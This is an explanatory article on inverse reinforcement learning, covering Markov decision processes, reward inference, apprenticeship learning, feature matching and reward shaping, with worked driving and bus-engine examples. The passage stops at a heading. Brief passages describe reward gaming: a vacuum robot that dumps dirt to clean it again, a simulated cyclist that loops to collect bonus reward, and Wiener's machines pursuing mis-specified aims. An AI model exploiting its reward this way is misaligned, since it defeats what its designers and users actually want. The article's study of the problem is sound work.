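# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: From Robotics Research to AI Safety

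## Rewards, policies and learning from a demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns high numbers to situations that suit the agent's aims and low numbers to those that do not. Roboticists took up IRL in the early 2000s for tasks that are easier to show than to describe, such as driving. From about 2014, AI safety researchers proposed it as a way for machines to learn what people value.

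Inverse reinforcement learning is so named because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Both problems use the same vocabulary.

### A driver as a Markov decision process

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) built one for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it repeatedly catches up with other cars and must respond to them.

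A state describes the situation at one instant. In the driving simulation, it consists of the lane the car is in (or the side of the road it has strayed onto) and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. An action is a choice open to the driver. The simulated car has five: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or drive off the road on either side. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, for each state and action. Steering left usually puts the car in the left lane, but the distance to the nearest car there depends on the traffic.

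The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. The highway simulator runs at ten steps a second, so with γ = 0.99 a reward ten seconds away would count for about 37%. The reward function R assigns a number to each state. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the driver's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a policy from some starting state s₀ is the discounted reward that the driver can expect by following it:

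V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Suppose the car is in the right lane and will hit a slower car three steps from now unless it changes lanes. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the right lane and 0 in the middle lane. A collision gives −20 and ends the drive. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Policy | Rewards, step by step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the right lane | 1, 1, 1, then −20 | −11.87 |
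| Move to the middle lane and remain there | 1, then 0 for good | 1.00 |
| Move out for three steps, then return | 1, 0, 0, 0, then 1 for good | 7.56 |

Overtaking has the higher value. If the road and the car stayed the same but the collision's reward in R were changed to +20, staying put would be worth 17.29, and the best available policy would be to hit the car in front.

The reinforcement learning problem is to find the policy with the highest value, given everything else. Where the MDP is small and fully known, Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, note that dynamic programming solves it. The method rests on an equation that the best achievable value V* must satisfy in every state:

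V*(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

The value of a state is its own reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state under the best action. When the transition probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list, a reinforcement learning algorithm tries actions and adjusts its value estimates based on the rewards it receives.

IRL keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but replaces the reward function R with observed behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. According to Adams and colleagues, he supposed that an observer has a record of the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reached the agent, and a model of the environment. The task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In the invented case,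 the observer watches a driver pull out, pass and return, and tries to infer the driver's reward for a collision. Even if the observer knows the other numbers, this behaviour shows only that the collision reward is below about 6.65, because overtaking is better than staying put for any value in that range. The reward could be −20, −2,000 or even a bonus of 5.

Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) supplied the first methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour and named two uses for them. One is the scientific study of what reward a natural system is optimising. The other is apprenticeship learning, which means learning to perform a task as well as a demonstrator does.

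### Rewards that are hard to write, and rewards that are wrong

Abbeel and Ng use driving to explain why they would rather learn R from a demonstrator than write it by hand. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and further still from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. These goals are easy to name, but a reward function needs a weight for each, and few people could say how many lane changes an extra metre of following distance is worth. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify the weights with any confidence. They add in a footnote that the "true" reward may be easy to state in English, for example as personal happiness, but hard to express as a function of the states in the model.

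In practice, they write, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. They judge how much this holds the field back from their own work on several robots and from conversations with engineers in industry, which is testimony rather than measurement. Adams and colleagues describe a different difficulty. For a robot arm that has to pick up an object, the obvious reward (something for a successful grasp, nothing otherwise) takes one line to write, but it gives the learning algorithm almost no feedback, and training can take a very long time.

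Adjusting a reward by hand assumes that someone can see a bad result and try again. Safety researchers worry about rewards whose flaws nobody notices in time. Their stock example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and met disaster when the wish was granted literally. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely.

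Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, set out the general worry early. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also warned that a machine trained on a war game whose rules of victory differ from what the country wants might win under those rules but still lose the country. Wiener retold the tale of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

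Wiener's argument concerns a machine whose purpose differs from its owner's because the owner communicated it incompletely, and which acts too fast or too irrevocably for anyone to step in. He warned that where both conditions hold, people need to make certain beforehand that they have given the machine the aim they actually hold and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He relied on fables, hypothetical cases and, for real machines, mostly programs that played checkers. Those programs could already beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of training, so he thought people could lose effective control of a machine before it surpassed them in general. Half a century later the article found new readers among people concerned with AI risk. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how closely some passages match the forum's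 own discussions.

Value alignment is the later name for the problem of giving a machine objectives that match what people want, including the trade-offs they would make. The problem covers both the weights in a self-driving car's objective and the goals given to Wiener's war machine. IRL is relevant because it would infer the objective from what people do, so nobody would have to specify it correctly in advance in words or a formula.

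### Copying the driver, or learning what the driver is after

If a good driver can be observed, the easiest approach is to copy them. Abbeel and Ng point out that replaying the driver's exact path is hopeless on a highway because the traffic is different every time. Behavioural cloning is more flexible, and it needs no reward function or planning. It treats the demonstration as a set of examples, each pairing a state with the driver's action in that state, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, much as one would train a program to label photographs.

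A policy fitted to an expert's demonstrations learns from states the expert visited, but its own actions determine which states it meets next. A small steering error takes the car somewhere slightly different, where the fit is a little worse, and the next error is likely to be larger. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the usual name for this mismatch between the expert's states and the policy's, covariate shift. For a robot hand, in an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the first error might be a misaligned grasp. A skilled demonstrator can make recovery harder to learn. Experts rarely come close to breaking a rule of the road, as *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) observes, so their logs contain almost nothing about how to recover from such situations.

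*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how badly a cloned policy's errors can compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, the task lasts T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The first mistake can come at any step, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The extra loss can therefore grow as T²ε, whereas independent mistakes would add only Tε.

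The difference is large in autonomous driving. The policy in Kieto's *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. At one error per 10,000 decisions, independent errors would average 0.12 per minute, while the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of up to 144. Some problems reach that bound, but many do not. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors can compound exponentially when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, and that changing the learning procedure alone does not prevent this.

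If the car ends up one length behind a slow lorry, a position the careful demonstrator never got into, the cloned policy outputs whatever its fitted function gives there. A planner that has the driver's reward function and a model of the road can work out that a collision would bring a low reward and that the left lane is free. The reward function also remains useful if the road turns wet, because collisions are as bad as before even though the transition probabilities change and the old actions may be wrong. This reasoning underlies the field's founding presupposition that the reward function is, in Abbeel and Ng's words, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

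The experiments only partly support the claim. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in which learning the reward clearly did better when the dynamics of the environment changed or the reward was simple. When the reward was complicated and the dynamics were fixed, learning the reward first added error, and direct copying did better. The same researchers later found that IRL could do better in that case too, given a good representation of the reward and the transitions. Learning a reward also doesn't remove the need for varied data. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* argues that the need is greater for a reward or value model, which requires examples on both sides of a boundary to place it. If a driver never comes close to a collision, for example, the data provide little evidence of which distances are unsafe.

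Cloning itself can also be improved. One way is to disturb the recorded paths artificially and train on the recoveries. Ross and colleagues proposed another, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learned policy drives, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the policy is retrained on the old data and these answers together. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows linearly with T instead of quadratically, but if one mistake ruins the rest of the drive, u grows with T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain cloning's. DAgger also needs an expert to remain available during training, to judge situations that no expert would have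 got into.

Plain cloning can still perform better than the bound suggests. Kieto trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, and reports that it then drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside the training set. There was no other traffic, the network received lane positions from the simulator's map, and Kieto describes the long drives as observed rather than measured. The result is fair evidence that cloning can work on an empty road when the training data covers it well, but it is weak evidence about driving on a busy highway.

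### An older name, and the path from 1998

Control engineers had a version of the inverse problem long before Russell's paper. They call it inverse optimal control, and they speak of costs where computer scientists speak of rewards. Adams and colleagues trace the idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimality, in which he asked when a given control rule is the best one for some cost. The early methods aimed at stability more than optimality, and they worked from a mathematical function that certifies stability instead of from demonstrations. In 2012 Aghasadeghi and colleagues replaced that function with observed trajectories, and since then "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" have been practically interchangeable.

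Russell posed the question of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. The first algorithms followed in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator in 2004. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues used noisy, imperfect records of real driving in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Around 2014 safety researchers took up value learning, the proposal that a machine should learn what to value instead of receiving a fixed objective. In 2016 a group that included Russell and Abbeel recast the problem as a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In 2017 the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained a system without a demonstrator. People judged which of two pieces of behaviour was better, and the system learned Atari games and a simulated backflip from their judgments.

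In 2018, Jordan Alexander introduced IRL to general readers in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, listing reasoning about people's values among the problems it might help solve, along with judging backflips and cleaning rooms. Demonstrations are still used daily for robots and cars, and in 2026 driving researchers are still looking for ways to cover the states that a good driver never enters.

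## The inverse problem: inferring a reward from behaviour

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on computational learning theory. The observer needs a record of the agent's behaviour, and also needs to know what the agent sensed and how its environment works. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian looks timid to an observer who cannot see the pedestrian. Without a model of the environment, the observer cannot tell what the driver gave up by braking.

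Russell was motivated by the two uses that he and Ng later named, science and apprenticeship. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, the reward functions of humans and animals can't be observed directly, so a researcher would have to infer them from behaviour. Course slides from McGill University (2024) give the examples of foraging bees and singing birds, which Ng and Russell discussed in 2000. A bee presumably trades nectar against flying time and the risk from predators, but nobody knows at what rate. Scientists had usually guessed a reward function and then tested the guess. In 1984, for instance, Hogan proposed that primates move their limbs to minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. IRL would instead infer the reward function from the movements.

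The observer in Russell's 1998 problem wants to explain an agent or learn its skill, so a wrong answer means a poor theory of bee behaviour or a clumsy robot. The problem did not concern AI safety. Russell did not claim that a machine that inferred a reward function would be safe, or that people should want it to pursue that reward.

### Controllers and bus engines

Kalman asked in 1964 what cost a given control rule minimises, and a small example shows what an answer looks like. Suppose a quantity x drifts away from zero at a rate equal to its own size, and a controller pushes back with force u, so that dx/dt = x + u. The controller follows the rule u = −kx. The candidate costs add up qx² + u² over time, where q is the weight on being off target relative to effort. The best rule for a given q has k = 1 + √(1 + q), and solving for q gives q = k² − 2k.

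A controller with k = 3 therefore acts as if q = 3. A controller with k = 1.5 also brings x back to zero, but it would need q = −0.75, which rewards being off target, so no cost function of this kind with a non-negative q makes its rule optimal. The inverse problem may therefore have no solution within a chosen family of cost functions. The solution for k = 3 is unique only because the formula fixes the weight on effort at 1, since doubling both weights leaves the optimal rule unchanged.

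Economists reached the inverse problem separately, through structural estimation, which fits the goals and beliefs in a model of a decision-maker to records of actual decisions. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Operations researchers had long assumed the costs and derived the best replacement schedule. Rust described his work as the "inverse" problem. He used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's schedule optimal.

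If only mileage mattered, Zurcher should have replaced every engine of a given type at the same reading. The readings across the fleet ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, too wide a spread for any such rule. Rust attributed the scatter to information that Zurcher had and the statistician lacked, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a shop with no free service bay. He objected to treating it as random error because that contradicts the assumption that Zurcher optimises. Under one convenient assumption about how this hidden information varies, the probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. IRL researchers later used the same formula to describe people who make mistakes.

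Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of the 1975 buses, although each replacement cost about 25% more. Rust's model explained this odd pattern through maintenance costs. He estimated that Zurcher saw monthly costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, but by only $1.70 on the 1975 ones.

Rust could not have derived dollar figures from Zurcher's decisions alone. Adding the same amount to operating costs at every mileage changes no decision, so he set the operating cost of a fresh engine to zero. He could not infer the scale of the costs from the decisions either, so he fixed it using the actual average price of a replacement, $9,499 for the newer buses. The discount factor was harder to infer. When Rust assumed that costs rise in a straight line with mileage, he could reject the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future.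 But when he let the cost function take any shape, the model fitted the data identically, to the last digit he printed, whether Zurcher ignored the future or weighed it almost equally with the present. Rust relied on outside knowledge to choose between the two, since a short-sighted Zurcher would have to believe that operating costs climb implausibly fast. He also showed Zurcher several curves for how the chance of replacement might rise with mileage, and Zurcher picked those that flatten out at 7 or 8%.

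Rust wanted to know the costs so that he could answer "what if" questions. Engine prices had hardly moved, so he could not tell from past purchases how many engines the company would buy at another price. His forward-looking and short-sighted models both match demand at the actual parts price of $4,343, but they predict different demand at other prices. Ambiguity in the reward function therefore affects the predictions that the function is needed to make.

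Researchers still use the case. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) resolved discrepancies in the archived data and replicated Rust's 12 original estimates and six main tests of short-sightedness. *Bus engine replacement* (2026), from the documentation for the econirl software, compares estimators on 40,000 simulated keep-or-replace decisions for which the programmers set the true costs.

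### The condition on a reward

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* began with the easiest version of the problem. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, and what the agent does in every state. The agent makes no mistakes. Russell's requirement to measure the agent's senses is unnecessary here, because in an MDP the agent and the observer both see the whole state.

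The derivation treats R and V as columns of numbers, one entry per state. For each action a, the matrix Pₐ has one row per state, giving the probability of each next state after action a. The observer may label the actions separately in each state, so the agent's chosen action can be called a₁ everywhere without loss of generality, as Parr (2024) notes in *Learning From Observing Behavior*. The matrix Pₐ₁ then gives the transition probabilities under the agent's policy.

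In this notation, the values under the agent's policy satisfy

V = R + γPₐ₁V, and therefore V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γPₐ₁ + γ²Pₐ₁² + …, which counts the agent's expected future visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying by R attaches a reward to each visit.

The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, this follows from the equation for optimal values. In every state, and for every other action a,

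R + γPₐ₁V ≥ R + γPₐV

The reward of the current state appears on both sides and cancels, and so does γ as long as it is above zero. Substituting the expression for V leaves a condition on R alone:

(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

A reward function makes the observed policy optimal if and only if it meets the condition. The limit of about 6.65 on the highway driver's collision reward came from the same kind of comparison, between overtaking and staying put.

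The condition also shows that many rewards fit any given policy. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and it is the main difficulty. R = 0 and every other constant reward always fit, because they make all policies equally good. If R fits, then so does R multiplied by any positive number, and the sum of two rewards that fit also fits. Every policy is therefore optimal for infinitely many rewards, whereas a controller may not be optimal for any cost in Kalman's family. Requiring a strict inequality, so that the observed policy is the only optimal one, rules out constant rewards but not rewards arbitrarily close to them.

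### An agent with two states

One example is a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. The agent switches from A to B and then stays in B for good. In either state, its chosen action leads to B and the other action leads to A, so the condition compares V(B) with V(A).

Staying in B for good is worth V(B) = R(B)/(1 − γ). Starting in A is worth V(A) = R(A) + γR(B)/(1 − γ). Subtracting gives

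V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A)

The policy is therefore optimal exactly when R(B) ≥ R(A). If we write the rewards as (R(A), R(B)), the pairs (0, 1), (0, 100) and (0, 0) all fit. So does (−7, −6), which means the agent may dislike both places. The condition rules out only rewards that put A above B, such as (1, 0). It doesn't include the discount factor, so we cannot infer the agent's patience from its behaviour either.

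More data of the same kind would not help, because the observer would see the same switch on every visit to A. An agent that sometimes slipped could reveal more, because the frequency of its slips might depend on how much it had at stake. But the observer would then need to know how the agent makes mistakes.

The candidates' differences start to matter when the world changes. Suppose the only way from A to B now leads through a third state, C, which has a known reward of −20, and let γ be 0.9. Staying in A is worth 0 under all three candidates with R(A) = 0. Going to B is worth −18 + 8.1 × R(B).

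| Candidate reward (A, B) | Value of going through C | Best plan from A |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −18 | Remain in A |
| (0, 1) | −9.9 | Remain in A |
| (0, 100) | 792 | Go to B |

An observer who picked (0, 1) when the true rewards were (0, 100) would predict the old behaviour perfectly but get the new behaviour wrong. This qualifies the field's claim that a reward function transfers better than a policy. The agent's true reward transfers, but one that merely fits the observed behaviour may not. An observer who could watch the agent deal with C would learn something about R(B), since the agent goes through C only if R(B) is at least about 2.2.

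### Three algorithms

Ng and Russell needed some way to choose among the rewards that fit, and they proposed two heuristics. The first prefers a reward under which the observed action beats the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, summed over the states. The second prefers small rewards, and in practice rewards that are zero in most states. Together they give the following problem:

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

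The minimum is over the actions other than a₁, and λ sets the weight of the second heuristic. R must satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry may exceed R_max in absolute value. Without this limit, scaling up a good R could increase the margin indefinitely. The constraints are linear, and a standard reformulation makes the objective linear too. The problem is therefore a linear program, which ordinary software can solve without getting stuck in a local optimum.

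In the two-state world, the margin in each state is R(B) − R(A), so the program maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). With R_max = 1, the answer is (−1, 1) when λ is below 2 and (0, 0) when λ is above 2. The pair (0, 1) appears only at λ = 2, as one of many tied answers. The heuristics are a reasonable way to get a usable answer, but they add no evidence about the agent. Nothing in its behaviour shows that it finds A as bad as it finds B good; that part of the answer comes from the margin heuristic and the limit R_max. The engineer also sets the size of the rewards by choosing R_max, much as Rust had to bring in a price from outside.

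A table with one reward per state is impossible when there are infinitely many states, as there are when position and speed vary continuously. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore writes the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, which are measurable properties of a state:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature alone were the reward. The unknowns are now the d weights, and the problem is still a linear program. The algorithm checks the optimality condition only at a sample of states, because it cannot check infinitely many. It also penalises violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, because the observed policy may not be optimal under any nontrivial combination of the chosen features.

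The third algorithm drops the assumption that the observer knows the whole policy. It has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is closer to what a roboticist would have, along with a simulator. It starts from one randomly chosen policy and proceeds in rounds:

1. Estimate the discounted total of each feature along the agent's trajectories, and along simulated trajectories from each policy found so far.
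2. Find weights under which the agent's trajectories earn more than those policies do, by as wide a margin as possible.
3. Solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for those weights, and add the resulting policy to the list.

Each round tests the current guess about the reward by finding a new policy that earns as much as possible under it. If that policy earns more than the agent did, the guess must be wrong, and the next round has to find weights under which the agent again earns the most. This takes a lot of computation, since every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Parr judges the algorithm not very practical or efficient, though still an important first step.

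The experiments were small. One used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent starts at the lower left and heads for the upper right, where the episode ends. The agent chooses among the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The true reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The programmer Shaz-5 repeated the experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and recovered a reward close to the true one. That is encouraging, but the second heuristic favours rewards of this kind, with a single rewarded square among 25.

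Another experiment used the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has an engine too weak to climb straight out and must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. Position and velocity both vary continuously, so this tested the version of the method that uses features. Ng and Russell used 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions of the car's position as features. These were well suited to the task because its usual reward, −1 per time step until the car reaches the top, also depends only on position. In both this experiment and the grid one, the "expert" was a policy computed for a reward the experimenters already knew. Such tests can show that the mathematics works, but they give little indication of how the method would cope with a person, for whom there is no known reward function to check the answer against.

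### Reward shaping

Work on reward shaping had already uncovered another source of ambiguity. Engineers often use this technique, adding bonus rewards to help an algorithm learn. A robot arm learning to grasp an object, for example, might receive a small reward for moving its hand closer. But the bonuses can backfire. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in loops and collect the bonus indefinitely.

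Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in this respect. An engineer assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, each potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. With the discounting, the two cancel:

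F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the starting state's potential remains. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Riding in a loop adds no net reward, because the cyclist loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may alter the optimal policy unless one knows more about the environment.

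This is useful to an engineer, but it means that an observer can never rule out a shaped reward. We can illustrate this with the earlier two-state agent, whose reward is (0, 1), by setting γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Move | Original reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The original reward pays the agent for being in B, while the shaped one rewards it for arriving, penalises it for leaving and gives it nothing for staying, yet both lead to the same optimal behaviour. Putting C in the way could distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 100), because those rewards imply different choices in some environments. But no change to the transitions between states can distinguish (0, 1) from its shaped version, because the shaping terms cancel whatever the transition probabilities are.

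Ng and Russell avoid most of this ambiguity by assigning rewards to states rather than moves. In the two-state world, a bonus can be written this way only if A and B have the same potential, in which case it adds a constant to the reward. But the observer imposes this format, and the behaviour doesn't show that the agent's aims fit it.

How much this matters depends on which of Russell's purposes the observer has. An apprentice can use the shaped reward just as well as the original and may learn faster from it. But a biologist who wants to know whether a bird values having a nest or building one cannot tell from the bird's optimal behaviour.

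## Apprenticeship learning: matching an expert without recovering the reward

An apprentice who only has to drive as well as the demonstrator doesn't need to know which of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations is the true one. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, like Ng and Russell's, alternates between guessing a reward and planning for it, but it outputs a policy. They warn in the abstract that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". They proved that the policy still earns nearly as much as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, provided that this reward depends only on features the engineer has listed.

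### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng keep the form of reward from Ng and Russell's second algorithm, a weighted sum of k known features φ with weights w:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is touching another car and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane. Every feature lies between 0 and 1. The engineer can measure all of them, so only the weights are unknown. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which limits the scale of the reward.

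The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features when the car follows that policy:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are a list of k numbers, each the expected discounted total of one feature. With γ = 0.9, a car that stays in the middle lane forever has a total of 10 for the middle-lane feature. The value of a policy is V(π) = w · μ(π), where w is the list of reward weights, so two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are.

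Near-equality is enough for near-equal value. Write π_E for the expert's policy and μ_E for its feature expectations, and suppose that the apprentice's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w is at most 1. This argument doesn't require the expert to be optimal. The apprentice can estimate μ_E by averaging the totals over the recorded demonstrations, and must then find a policy that matches this estimate. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents this as the practical way to avoid the ambiguity of rewards.

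The guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the listed features. Abbeel and Ng show that it weakens gradually if the features miss a small part of the true reward. With γ = 0.99, a missing part of at most 0.01 per step can lower the apprentice's total reward by at most 2 out of a possible 100. If the expert slows down for pedestrians and no feature represents them, the missing part is large and the guarantee is weak. The need for a complete list of features is one reason the result does not carry over to human values.

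### A coin flip that equals the expert

A two-lane road can be described with two features, being in the left lane and being in the right lane. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the expectations of these two features always add up to 10. One policy keeps mostly right and has feature expectations (2, 8). Another keeps mostly left and has (8, 2). The expert changes lanes often and has (5, 5).

The apprentice can match the expert by tossing a fair coin before each drive to choose a policy, then following that policy for the whole drive. This gives (5, 5) on average.

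| Weights (left, right) | Mostly right | Mostly left | Coin flip | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0.3, −0.7) | −5 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns agree for every possible weighting, but neither of the two policies drives like the expert. A passenger who wanted to spend time in each lane on every trip would never get to. The guarantee doesn't cover that preference because it isn't linear in the features.

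Matching the expert also doesn't determine the weights. If we knew that the expert was optimal, the weights would have to be equal, because (5, 5) lies halfway between two achievable points and neither could earn more reward than the expert. But equal weights could be positive, negative or zero, and in each case both lanes give the same reward. If the expert may be suboptimal, as Abbeel and Ng allow, every row of the table remains possible.

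Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that every such mixture has an equivalent ordinary policy, which depends only on the current state and makes the coin unnecessary. For each state and action, the construction averages the expected discounted visits under the component policies. The new policy then picks each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state. It has the same feature expectations as the mixture, and therefore the same value under every weighting, but it can change lanes within a single drive.

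### The max-margin loop and the projection method

In a realistic problem, the apprentice must first find suitable policies to mix. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds them in rounds, like Ng and Russell's, starting from any policy. Each round finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t. If t is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it adds the best policy for those weights to the list and begins another round.

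Finding the weights is the inverse reinforcement learning step. Ng and Russell's versions were linear programs, but limiting the length of w makes this one a quadratic program. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points. Here the expert's totals form one group and the totals of the policies found so far form the other.

The loop stops when no weighting makes the expert better than every policy on the list by more than ε. At least one policy is therefore at most ε worse than the expert under the true reward, but the algorithm does not identify which. Abbeel and Ng suggest having a person inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, one can compute the mixture of policies whose totals are closest to the expert's, which requires at most k + 1 policies.

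Suppose traffic on the two-lane road keeps both totals between 2 and 8, and the algorithm starts with the policy that keeps mostly to the right. The expert's advantage over this policy is (3, −3), so the first round gives weights of about (0.71, −0.71) and a margin of 4.24. The best policy for these weights keeps mostly to the left. Any weights that rank the expert above one of these two policies rank it below the other, so the widest margin is now 0 and the loop stops. Every pair of equal weights attains this margin, including (0, 0).

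If the algorithm had started with the policy that keeps mostly left, its first weights would have been (−0.71, 0.71), even though the expert is the same in both cases. The weights reflect how the policies found so far differ from the expert. The search needs this information, but reading the weights as the expert's preferences would be a mistake.

The projection method shows this more clearly and needs no quadratic-programming software during the search. It keeps a single point, the totals of the best mixture so far, and sets the weights to the expert's totals minus that point. After each new policy, it moves the point along the straight line towards the new policy's totals, stopping where the line is closest to the expert's totals. In the example, the point moves from (2, 8) towards (8, 2) and stops at (5, 5). The weights are then exactly (0, 0), the degenerate reward that fits every policy.

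*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two problems. The goal in IRL is to find weights under which no policy does much better than the expert, while the goal in apprenticeship learning is to find a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every allowed weighting. On the two-lane road, the zero weights solve the IRL problem and the coin flip solves the apprenticeship problem.

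Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions of their algorithm stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

The number of demonstrations m is sufficient, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Neither formula depends on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. Both values grow with the number of features, because the apprentice only has to estimate k totals. Even so, with 64 features, an error of 10% of the highest possible value and δ = 0.05, the second formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations.

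Zahavy and colleagues later reduced the number of rounds. They noticed that the projection method is essentially the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956, and added a known refinement, which removes weight from earlier policies in the mixture that no longer help. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of rounds under the original bound, but adds only a fixed number with the refinement.

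### A grid and a highway

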